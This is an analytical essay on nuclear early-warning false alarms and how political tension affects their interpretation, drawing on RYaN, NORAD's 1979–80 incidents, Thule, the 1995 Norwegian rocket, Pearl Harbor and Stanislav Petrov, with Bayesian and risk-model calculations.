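No published order shows either country making this change automatically. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, cited evidence that both superpowers believed they would be forced into launch on warning in a serious crisis, and Barrett and colleagues assumed the change in their model. Paul Nitze, who had worked on American nuclear policy since the 1940s, said that launch on warning during an intense crisis would be "inexcusably dangerous" because of the risk of a false alarm.

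Hayes found a smaller change in a released document, the 2011 rulebook of US Strategic Command, in the part on missiles aimed at troops in a region. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile report. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The second action guards against sending a report by accident, so dropping it does not change the standard of evidence. But it is a clear case of a written procedure that removes a check because tension has risen, and the reports go to commanders who may be facing a nuclear-armed opponent.

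### How RYaN could inflate strategic warning

If intelligence counts as a sensor, it needs the same scrutiny as other sensors, because an intelligence service can produce false strategic warning for itself. The KGB's RYaN programme, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", is an example. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced it in 1981 and told officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war and that they must watch for signs of a surprise attack.

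Much of what is known about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain and passed on the instructions he received. KGB headquarters told its London officers to count the lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings, and to watch for changes in blood collection and unusual contacts with church leaders and bankers. According to Gordievsky, officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. The reports alarmed headquarters, which then asked for more information.

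Most of these signs had likelihood ratios close to 1. Officials work late before a budget, during a strike or in any foreign crisis, so lighted windows are almost as likely without a planned attack as with one. An observer who knows how many windows are usually lit can discount them, but an observer under orders to find signs of attack will report them. If analysts receive ten such reports, all caused by the same week of late meetings, and treat each as doubling the odds of attack, they will multiply the odds by 1,024. That increase is as large as the difference between calm and crisis in the illustrative example, though none of it reflects American preparation for war.

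The KGB also used a computer model, described in a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was released in 2015. The model combined about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet experts considered 60 percent safe and anything below 40 percent dangerously weak. By 1984 the figure was about 45 percent.

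The score measured Soviet weakness. Soviet leaders reasoned that a much stronger opponent would be tempted to strike, so a low score might justify a somewhat higher prior estimate of the chance of an attack. But it could not show that an attack was coming this month rather than in five years, and it would also fall if the Soviet economy slowed, whatever Washington was planning. Because the score was recalculated every month, it could easily look like an instrument reading, and with 40,000 inputs it was hard to see which ones had caused a fall.

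How far RYaN affected the warning crews is unknown. Its reports went to the KGB and the political leadership, who could raise the readiness level. Podvig's account suggests that a higher level could change how the command system treated a satellite signal, but no public document traces a RYaN report through all these steps. The historian Simon Miles, working from Eastern bloc archives, argues that the programme was still at an early stage during the tense autumn of 1983. RYaN is therefore better evidence of how strategic warning can go wrong than of a false warning that nearly caused a war.

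### What the risk models found

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much these rules matter. Marsh started from NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983. Six alerts led to Threat Assessment Conferences in those seven years, and Marsh rounded this to one serious false alarm a year.

At one such alarm a year, a president who launched on any of them would start an accidental war after an average of one year. Marsh called this a lower bound, since a president might well refuse to launch. Launch under attack would require two false alarms to overlap. A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive and a launch order takes at least three minutes to carry out, which leaves 27 minutes for the second alarm to start. The chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051, so the average wait would be about 19,467 years.

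The gap between one year and 19,467 years depends on the alarms being independent. If one serious false alarm in a hundred came from a cause that affected both kinds of sensor, the 19,467-year wait would fall to about a century. A real launch is such a cause, because satellites and radars can both detect it correctly. Marsh wrote that the sensor site had seen no launch in any of the six serious cases. That does not fit the conference of March 1980, when the Soviet Union had fired missiles in an exercise and the mistake was about where they might land. Using two kinds of sensor protects leaders well against faulty equipment, but much less well against misreading the purpose of a real missile launch.

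Marsh's figures are for peacetime. Wallace and colleagues considered a long crisis in which both sides had adopted launch on warning. Using NORAD's figures, they concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack would occur in about 50% of such crises. This is the chance of the alarm, not the chance that a leader would launch in response. They did not estimate how often such crises happen.

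Barrett and colleagues tried to model the whole sequence, from the first false alarm to the leader's decision. They assumed that false alarms arrive at random at the rates NORAD recorded, with each of the seven annual counts equally likely. In their model, only an alarm that reaches a Threat Assessment Conference can go on to the president in calm periods. In a crisis, an alarm from the lower conference can also go on to the president if nobody has explained it before time runs out. They based the crisis rule on Blair's report that NORAD would treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, and reasoned that an unresolved alarm resembles an outage in how often it occurs and how long it lasts.

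The probability that a given false alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is

exp(−w/y)

Here w is the number of minutes available for a decision and y is the average number of minutes needed to explain an alarm. The formula assumes that an alarm is equally likely to be explained in any minute, however long it has already lasted.

In a thirty-day crisis, about 12.2 alarms would occur if they arrived at 149 a year, the middle value of NORAD's seven counts. Suppose each takes an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve. If the crew has 20.25 minutes to decide, exp(−20.25/3.5), or about 0.3%, of alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline. The chance of at least one such alarm during the crisis is 1 − exp(−12.2 × 0.003), or about 4%. If the crew has 3.25 minutes, 40% of alarms would be unresolved at the deadline, and the chance of at least one rises to about 99%, though the alarms and the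 crew's skill are the same. With these inputs, a limit of about ten minutes would give the 50% that Wallace and colleagues reported.

The results are also very sensitive to y, which Barrett and colleagues allowed to vary between one and six minutes. The 4% rises to 34% when y is six minutes and falls to about two in a hundred million when y is one minute. NORAD has published no record of how long individual alarms took to resolve, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge choosing the exponential curve for mathematical reasons.

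An unresolved alarm may also give little reason to fear an attack. Marsh criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every evaluation conference as a false alarm that could cause a war. Most of these conferences concerned natural phenomena or single objects, and Marsh noted that one apparent missile is much less convincing than a massive launch. A president told that officers still could not explain one hot spot in Siberia might not consider launching. Marsh's objection also applies to the later model.

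Barrett and colleagues calculated the yearly chance of an accidental war between the United States and Russia under two sets of assumptions. In "Danger Calm", leaders might launch on a false alarm in calm periods as well as in crises, and the average chance was 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. In "Safe Calm", leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, and the average was 1%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%. Crises therefore accounted for about half of the risk in the Danger Calm case.

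### Why short crises carry half the modelled risk

Barrett and colleagues put the annual chance of a crisis between 0 and 6%, most likely 2%, which averages 2.7%. They assumed a crisis would last 13 to 30 days, or 21.5 on average. Multiplying 0.027 by 21.5/365 gives about 0.0016, so in their model the two countries spend 0.16% of the time in crisis, or about fourteen hours a year. If half the risk falls in those hours, an hour of crisis is more than 600 times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

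In their plain-language summary, Barrett and colleagues attribute the extra danger in a crisis to interpretation, since people are more likely to take the same event for a real attack when tension is high. In their model, leaders' readiness to launch explains very little of the difference. Once a false alarm has reached leaders at the highest conference, the average chance that they launch is one half in a crisis and one third in calm, so this step makes a crisis only 1.5 times as dangerous.

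Both fractions start from the assumption that every probability of launch is equally likely, not from a study of leaders under stress. That assumption gives an average of one half, which is the figure for a crisis because there are no crisis cases to change it. The one calm case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, lowers the average to one third because Russia did not launch. If leaders had received a false alarm during one crisis and held back, the two fractions would be equal.

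The changed rule has a much larger effect. In calm periods, an average of 0.86 alarms a year can go on to the president in each country. In a crisis, alarms that the lower conference leaves unresolved can go to the president too. If the apparent attacker is equally likely to be a submarine or a land-based missile, and each decision time takes its most likely value, about 35% of the lower conference's alarms remain unresolved. The number that can reach the president then rises to about 51 a year, 60 times the rate in calm periods. Nearly all of the increase comes from apparent submarine attacks, so the model also shows a large benefit from keeping submarines away from the other side's coast.

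A simple calculation separates the effects. It leaves out nuclear terrorism, which adds little in the model, and assumes at first that an eligible alarm is as likely to reach the president in calm as in crisis.

| What changes in a crisis | Share of the total risk that falls in crises |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16% |
| Leaders' readiness to launch | 0.24% |
| The rule on which alarms can reach the president | about 9% |
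| Both | about 12% |
| Full model as published | about 50% |

The rule and the leaders together account for a factor of 90, which leaves a factor of about seven in the published result unexplained. The remainder probably comes from how Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance that an eligible alarm goes on to the president. Because there is no known American case, they used a formula whose average is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier alarms that went no further. Two alarms a year for 37 years makes 74 alarms, which gives an average of 1 in 76. Crises have been so rare that there are far fewer past alarms to count, so the estimate for them is much higher. After nine alarms, for example, it would be 1 in 11, about seven times as large. The factor of seven is approximate because the published averages are rounded to one digit.

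Much of the modelled danger in a crisis therefore reflects a lack of experience, as does part of the "half the risk" estimate. This does not mean that crises are safe. Barrett and colleagues also point out that if false alarms had been less frequent, the modelled risk would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms, because the model would contain fewer examples of officers dismissing them.

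The factor of 60 is the best support for the view that procedure can matter more than mood, but it assumes that NORAD treated outages as Blair described, that an unexplained alarm counts as an outage, and that Russia does much the same. If any of these assumptions is false, most of the increase disappears.

### Which numbers are data

Very few of the inputs are measurements:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
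| 43 to 255 evaluation conferences a year, and six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years | NORAD's counts for 1977–83, for the United States only |
| A crisis in about 2.7% of years | Judgement, from one to three crises in fifty years |
| A crisis lasting 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| One sensor is enough in a crisis | Blair's and other analysts' accounts |
| An unresolved alarm counts as a sign of attack | Assumption, by analogy with sensor outages |
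| 1 to 6 minutes on average to resolve an alarm | Earlier models |
| 0 to 25.5 minutes to decide | Estimates by Wallace and colleagues |
| Leaders launch in one third of cases in calm | One case, in which they did not launch |
| Leaders launch in half of cases in a crisis | No cases |
| Russian false alarms and procedures resemble American ones | Assumption |

Even the number of conferences depended partly on procedure. Marsh attributed the rise from 43 to 255 to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a decision by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to change the criteria for convening a conference. Some of the increase is therefore not evidence that the equipment was wrong more often.

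History provides only a weak check on the final figures. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental war would rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual risk above 8%. Their averages of 1% and 2% fall below that limit, but so would a risk of one in a million. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* reports that published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war range from zero to certainty and rest largely on intuition.

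Newer data would help most on how often false alarms occur and how long they take to resolve. NORAD stopped releasing its counts in the mid-1980s, and Hayes found no current public equivalent. The workload has changed since then. Operators at the main American satellite warning base may see between six and twenty missiles on an uneventful shift, but recent wars have produced hundreds of launches in a day. Barrett's 2016 study for RAND found that the United States did not appear to have any consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

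## Alerts explained away when war seemed unlikely

If political tension makes crews more likely to believe an alert, they should be more likely to doubt one in calm periods. Later accounts of several famous false alarms support this better than records from the time do. In the usual account, someone remembered that war was unlikely and looked for another explanation. The records mostly give technical reasons for the doubt, and relations with Moscow were often worse than "calm" suggests.

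### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, the new US early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the stated certainty as 99.9 percent. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. Its pulses took about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return, and by then it had sent newer ones. It timed each echo from the latest pulse, so the moon seemed only a few thousand kilometres away. The 99.9 percent can only have described how closely the echoes resembled missiles, not how likely an attack was.

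In popular accounts, the alert was dismissed because of the political situation. In Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asks his intelligence chief where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev is and learns that he is at the United Nations in New York. Slemon reasons that the Soviets would not fire on their own leader, and calls off the alert. Commonplace Facts (2025) tells the same story but adds some technical oddities. The computer could not determine where the missiles would land, and it reported a thousand of them, although US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four.

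Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues give a much shorter account in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly secret history written for the Pentagon. The radar predicted no impact points, and both NORAD and Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false. Their account does not mention Khrushchev.

The missing impact points may have been weaker evidence of a false alarm than they seem. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force study, Thule had been operating for only four days and contractors had not finished calibrating it. It had search radars, but the tracking radar, which was supposed to reduce false alarms and help predict where missiles would land, wasn't finished until July 1961. If Thule would have struggled to predict impact points for real missiles too, their absence was little reason to dismiss the alert. The station's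 newness was a better reason for doubt, since nobody yet knew how often it gave false alarms. Ray also casts some doubt on the figure of four missiles, because planners in 1957 had expected the Soviet Union to have 100 by 1960, though a thousand was implausible either way.

Other retellings exaggerate the danger. Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace organisation, reproduces a 1973 account in which aircraft took off, crews fuelled missiles and twenty minutes passed before anyone understood the mistake. Wainstein and colleagues report none of this. The account also calls the radar White Alice, which was actually a communications network in Alaska.

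The year 1960 was also tense. In May the Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris had collapsed over it. If Slemon did ask about Khrushchev, he was relying on the Soviet leader's whereabouts rather than a general sense that war was unlikely. This was useful evidence, because a leader planning an attack would probably stay out of the target country. But Khrushchev had been in New York since 19 September, so his visit had already made an attack less likely before the radar alert. Slemon would have been justified in counting the visit as a reason to doubt the alert only if he had not already taken it into account.

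### NORAD's false attacks of 1979 and 1980

The simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's displays on 9 November 1979 was much more convincing than the echoes at Thule. In a memorandum that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Carter why officers had rejected the warning. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally, and the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites no launches. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, which received some sensor data directly, noticed the contradictions in less than a minute. By Brown's account, the conference judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

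Brown gave Carter no political reason for the doubt. But he had an interest in a technical explanation, because he was arguing that the warning system had worked. Washington also wanted to reassure its NATO allies, who were about to decide whether to accept new American missiles in Europe. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* told diplomats what to say about the false alarm and warned that Moscow was trying to weaken support for the missiles.

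That December, NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). This fits the Union of Concerned Scientists' view that low tension made the staff sceptical, but the sensor evidence could explain their doubt just as well. The Archive describes US-Soviet relations as already difficult by then, although the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was still some weeks away.

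Later writers also disagree with Brown about what the forces did. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that commanders had not raised the readiness of any nuclear forces. Ten fighters did take off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard.

By June 1980, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and relations were much worse. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. A faulty chip was replacing zeros with 2s in the messages that NORAD sent continuously to test its lines. NORAD could not see the false numbers because it had no display of the messages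 it sent to the other command posts.

Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for having rejected the data within minutes, none of which depended on the state of relations with Moscow. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

The response continued despite this disbelief. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructed the night from declassified documents. Bomber crews were starting their engines two minutes after the first display. NORAD judged the information false at 2:40, but the Pentagon's duty officer still called a Threat Assessment Conference at 2:49. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off during the conference, which lasted until 2:57. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the officer had called it to make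 sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers that explanation too generous because the officer could have ended the matter much earlier.

On 6 June the false numbers reappeared while NORAD was running its computers as it had on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault. Strategic Air Command sent its bomber crews to their aircraft again and took seventeen minutes to end its response. Podvig attributes this to checklists written on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute. If that is right, it limits how much a calm period can help, because officers who doubt an alert may still follow procedures written with war in mind.

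One senior official seems to have believed a false alarm even though there was no crisis at the time. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball to June 1980, which fits the hour better. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the details may be unreliable. But in this account, Brzezinski changed his mind because the other systems had detected nothing, and the political situation had apparently not reassured him.

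### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar detected a rocket climbing from the coast of northern Norway. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. To them the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. Even one missile could have been the start of an attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia might have blinded its radars before a larger strike.

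The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The Cold War was over and Russia was on fairly good terms with the United States, yet this alert went further than any of the American ones. Those good relations are the usual explanation for Russia's restraint. Russia also had a technical reason to hold back, because radar data showed within minutes that the rocket was heading out to sea, away from Russia. There is no public record of what Yeltsin and his officers said to each other, so it is unclear how much each reason mattered.

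They may not even have been close to a decision. Some sceptics suspect that Yeltsin played up the episode to look strong during the war in Chechnya. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) list the rocket among 60 incidents in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* but decline to say how near any of them came to war, because experts disagree. Some think many such incidents came quite close, while others think none has since 1945. This doubt also applies to the model of accidental war described earlier, because the rocket incident was the only calm-period case it could draw on.

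### A real attack at Opana

The habit of looking for a harmless explanation, which is useful when an alert is false, helped a real attack get through on 7 December 1941. Two army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating a mobile radar at Opana, near the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii. Shortly after seven in the morning they detected a very large group of aircraft about 130 miles to the north, the first Japanese planes on their way to Pearl Harbor. When the privates telephoned the information centre, about 35 minutes before the bombing began, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on his second shift there, told them not to worry about it.

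Tyler thought the aircraft were American B-17 bombers arriving from California. On his way to work he had heard Hawaiian music on the radio, and a friend had told him that the station played all night when bombers were coming in. A dozen B-17s did arrive, during the attack.

The expected bombers made the radar echo much weaker evidence of an attack, because some echo was likely that morning whether or not the Japanese came. Tyler's explanation accounted for planes to the north, but not for an echo larger than any Lockard had seen before. The first wave had more than 180 aircraft, and asking about the number of planes might have changed Tyler's mind.

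Opana is a poor example of political calm, though, because negotiations with Japan had broken down and Washington had sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning on 27 November. Most of the commanders expected an attack on the Philippines or Southeast Asia, and the person who answered the telephone call from Opana still expected a quiet Sunday.

### When a small chance justifies a warning

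American naval intelligence had also interpreted the Japanese carriers' radio silence as harmless, concluding that they were still in home waters. Blum and Paté-Cornell use their model to show what a more careful analyst could have inferred from that silence in the ten days before the attack. They do not include the Opana radar.

The model assumes that the carriers were in the Japanese port of Sasebo on 26 November and starts with probabilities for where they were going. Given the diplomatic breakdown and a report that Japanese task forces were gathering, those probabilities are 85.5% for Manila Bay and 9.5% for Oahu.

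For each half-day that follows, the model first assigns a probability to each of the carriers' possible positions, based on how far they could have sailed and which target they might be heading for. It then adjusts these probabilities for what the listeners heard. Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated the chance of silence at 80% if the carriers were at home or far out in the ocean, 50% if they were near a likely target, and 20% if they were near Japan's Pacific island bases. The model multiplies the probability of each position by the matching figure, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

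Suppose the carriers are equally likely to be in the open ocean or near the island bases. One silent half-day makes the ocean four times as likely as the bases, and if the carriers stay put, a second makes it sixteen times as likely. In the real calculation, the odds change a little more slowly because it allows a 3% chance that both American listening stations were out of order. Each update also changes the probable target, since some positions make sense only on the way to Hawaii.

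On 6 December, after ten days of silence, the model estimated only a 2.5% chance of an attack on Oahu within a week. Yet it had already recommended warning Oahu on 2 December, when the chance was even lower.

Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from a surprise attack on Oahu at 1 and the loss from a warning at 0.00001. Timing aside, a warning is therefore worthwhile if the chance of attack is above about 1 in 100,000. Their model does not recommend a warning until 2 December, when further delay would risk leaving too little time. This is because it assumes that the fleet needs only two days to prepare and that delaying a warning slightly reduces the loss from it.

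The date deserves little weight because Blum and Paté-Cornell found no record of how commanders weighed these consequences. They supplied their own values, and the result is very sensitive to them. They also point out that the model cannot show that a prior is wrong. Oahu's prior probability of attack was far lower than Manila's, and ten days of silence did not raise it to Manila's level.

The model also assumes that an attack is coming somewhere, sooner or later, so a warning can be premature but never false. That assumption was reasonable in December 1941, but it would not be for a missile-warning officer in peacetime, when practically every alert is false and a threshold of 1 in 100,000 might mean acting on most of them.

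Still, even an unlikely threat can be worth acting on. Tyler could have been nearly sure that the planes were B-17s and telephoned his commander anyway, because a needless call would have done almost no harm.

### Would a crisis have changed the outcome?

Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied these accidents, argued that serious tension with Moscow could have made the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 more dangerous. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his view, officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers, or worse. Testing this would require two crews who saw the same signal, one in a calm period and one in a crisis, and no two of these incidents are similar enough to compare in this way.

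The closest comparison is between the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. Both times, a NORAD fault produced a false attack warning that the sensors contradicted, and officers rejected it within minutes. Relations had worsened sharply between the two alarms, but the precautions were not consistently stronger in June. In November fighters took off and, by Brown's account, the nuclear bombers did nothing. In June the bomber crews started their engines, but no fighters took off. The November display showed a realistic attack, while the June numbers were nonsense, and by June the crews had been through the November alarm. If tension had made officers more willing to believe a warning, the poor quality of the June display could have hidden the effect.

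A bigger problem is that the sensor evidence was strong enough to settle both cases at any level of tension. In the earlier illustrative example, the chance of attack in a crisis fell from 49% to about 5% when one independent sensor showed no sign of attack. Here neither the satellites nor the radars showed any sign of one, and a second negative result of the same kind would cut the chance to about 0.2%. A crew that reasoned correctly would therefore have disbelieved the November display even in a crisis, so we can learn almost nothing about the effect of calm from the crew's disbelief in a calmer period.

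Sagan could still be right about the bombers, because commanders could send them up without much belief in an attack. In a crisis, commanders might have thought even a 0.2% chance of attack was enough, and bombers could have taken off in response to a false alarm that nobody in the command post believed.

Political expectations could more easily affect how people read the Thule and Norwegian rocket alerts, because each came from a single radar. These cases also have the poorest records of what people were thinking. Official reports may leave out political reasons, because doubting an alert on a hunch about Moscow sounds less professional than checking the satellites. Popular accounts tend to overemphasize them, because Khrushchev's presence in New York is a more dramatic explanation than a radar with missing parts.

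Alerts explained away in calm periods would have to be compared with false alarms during crises. The National Security Archive notes that false alarms occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, several of them involving NORAD, and none led to war. High tension evidently does not always make people act on a false alarm. But those signals had their own faults and contradictions, and nobody can test how operators would have read the same signals in a calmer year.

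## Why Petrov judged the 1983 alert false

The best-known Soviet false alarm came at a very tense time. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a programme to build space-based weapons that could shoot down missiles. NATO was preparing to put Pershing II nuclear missiles in West Germany, and the KGB was already looking for signs of a surprise attack through its RYaN operation. On 1 September Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes the security scholar Tom Nichols, who calls the period "an ongoing war scare". If tension makes people believe alerts, Stanislav Petrov should have believed the one he received on 26 September.

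### The night of the alert

Petrov was a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet warning satellites. He was an engineer who normally worked on the system's software. He told the Danish journalist Anna Libak that he was standing in for a friend as duty officer on the night of the alert and had written the instructions for the technical staff. Libak (2004), in *Nuclear War*, gives one of the fullest accounts of what followed.

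The nine Oko satellites, in long elliptical orbits, took turns watching the American missile fields from a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against space. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) explains that the designers also chose this angle so that the atmosphere would absorb more of the sunlight reflected from below. Radars around the Soviet border could give leaders at most about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites might extend that to 30. The system went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on a book by the journalist David Hoffman.

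Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and the word "launch" lit up on a large red screen. The system reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and gave the alert its highest reliability rating. About a minute later the siren went off again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". His crew stood up and looked at him, and he had to shout at them to get back to work.

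One of Petrov's two other possible sources of evidence was a group of operators who watched monitors for launches. A real missile appeared on the monitors as a bright, funnel-shaped trail that grew longer until it passed out of view. Petrov had seen many such trails during American tests, but the operators saw none that night.

The other source was ground radar, but it could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack. By Forden and colleagues' figures, a missile from Montana would have come into radar view roughly fifteen minutes after launch. Petrov decided in two to five minutes, depending on the interview.

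Accounts differ about what Petrov reported. The BBC article states that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but also that he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. His account to Libak helps to reconcile these statements. The next command post up had received the alert automatically, so he could not keep it secret. He called his superior there and blurted out that this was insane. The superior replied that he could see the alert too, and told Petrov to calm down and do his job. Petrov then called to say that the alarm was false, rather than confirming it.

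Petrov told the BBC that he knew he was right only after 23 minutes had passed and nothing had happened. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight. Forden and colleagues calculated that the satellite, the Montana missile field and the sun were almost exactly in line when the siren sounded. Near the autumn equinox, high clouds in that position could reflect sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer reported one launch after another.

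According to GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), Petrov checked other satellites and their data also seemed to confirm the attack. This does not fit the reflection explanation, because a reflection that is blinding from one angle should be invisible from a very different one. Forden and colleagues note that the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic the following year for a second view of the same missile fields. That would have made little sense if several satellites had already given the same false alarm.

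### The reasons he gave

In 1999, Petrov explained why he had judged the alert false to Hoffman, then a reporter for The Washington Post. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) quotes him describing "a funny feeling in my gut" and saying that people do not start a war with only five missiles. He also told Hoffman that he distrusted the new system and that ground radar had not confirmed the attack.

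In three interviews from about 2004, Petrov again emphasised the size of the attack. He told Libak that when the first launch appeared, he thought a single missile would not be a nuclear war. He also reasoned that the Americans knew an attack would bring terrible retaliation, and that they were militant but not suicidal. In the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, he said the United States would not launch a nuclear war from a single position. He said that if he had used only his brain, he would have had to report the strike as real. Yet he told the Sun Journal that five missiles fitted neither his training nor his logic, because a first strike would involve hundreds.

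Petrov gave different reasons in later interviews. In 2013 he told the BBC that the alert had seemed suspiciously strong and clear. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that this was possible in the circumstances. In 2015 he told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about whether he would start a third world war (The Times of Israel, *32 years ago, this man saved the world*). That same year he told a TIME reporter that he had not wanted to be the one responsible for starting such a war, a remark Shuster published after Petrov's death in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (2017).

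| Interview | Attack too small | Distrust of the system | No confirmation | Gut feeling | Unwilling to start a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Radar | Yes | – |
| Libak, 2004 | Yes | Yes | Monitors | – | – |
| South China Morning Post, about 2004 | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Sun Journal, 2004 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| BBC, 2013 | – | Yes | Monitors | – | – |
| The Times of Israel, 2015 | – | Yes | Radar | – | Denied |
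| Shuster, interview in 2015 | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| GBH, interview in 2016 | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |

The size of the attack appears as a reason in all four earlier interviews and in none of the four later ones. Petrov may have mentioned it in the later ones too, since journalists choose what to print. The earlier interviews were closer to the event, so the size of the attack is probably the best-supported of his reasons.

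Even in 1999, Petrov was recalling a few minutes from sixteen years before, and he had long known that the alarm was false and why. According to Shuster, he had worked with colleagues on the six-month investigation that found the cause. What he learned then could easily have become part of his memory of the night. For instance, he told Libak that just before midnight he had noticed the line between day and night dividing the United States in two, and that the sudden darkness might have confused the satellite. But at midnight in Moscow it was afternoon in New York, and the whole mainland United States was in daylight. Forden and colleagues place the line across the North Pole. Petrov may have seen something like it on his screen, but the detail cannot be right as printed.

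The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile assessment from a Moscow think tank, accuses Petrov of embellishing the story. It points out that he said in some interviews that the rules forbade him to use the monitor operators' reports, and in others that those reports helped him decide. Both could be true, because an officer can be swayed by evidence he is not allowed to use. Petrov told the BBC that the protocol required a decision based on the computer's output. The article also claims, without citing a source, that the army discharged him for talking about the incident. Petrov told Libak that he left in 1984 because his wife was ill.

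### How tension and disbelief fit together

Political tension may have affected Petrov even though he judged the alert false. In the illustrative crisis used earlier, a single alert brought the odds of attack to 0.95, a probability of 49%. That figure is based only on the fact that an alert occurred, but Petrov also knew what the alert showed.

Suppose half of all false alarms show a handful of missiles, but only one real attack in a hundred would begin that way. A display of five missiles is then 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack fall to 0.95/50, or 0.019, and its probability falls from 49% to about 2%. In a calm period, the same display would have meant a probability of only about 0.002%. Tension therefore made an attack about a thousand times more likely, but the small number of missiles still made it improbable.

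How an operator reads a warning can depend on what kind of attack he expects, as well as how strongly he expects one. Petrov's instructors had told him that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles launched together to cripple the Soviet Union before it could respond. Someone who firmly expected that kind of attack had good reason to doubt a report of five missiles, however frightened he was.

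Petrov's expectation that a real attack would be large would have made a larger false alarm more convincing. If nine out of ten real attacks would show hundreds of missiles and only one in a hundred false alarms did, a display of hundreds would have raised the probability of a real attack from 49% to about 99%. The true rate for false alarms may be higher than one in a hundred, since NORAD's displays had shown false attacks of that size in November 1979 and June 1980. Petrov was lucky that the false alarm caused by clouds over Montana showed so few missiles.

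Petrov also avoided treating the five launch reports as independent evidence. They all came from one satellite looking at one missile field, so they could have the same cause, and they did. If an officer had counted each of the last four as separate evidence that doubled the odds of an attack, the odds would have risen from 0.95 to about 15, a probability of 94%. The computer's message became more alarming with more reports, but Petrov noticed that five was still a low number for an attack.

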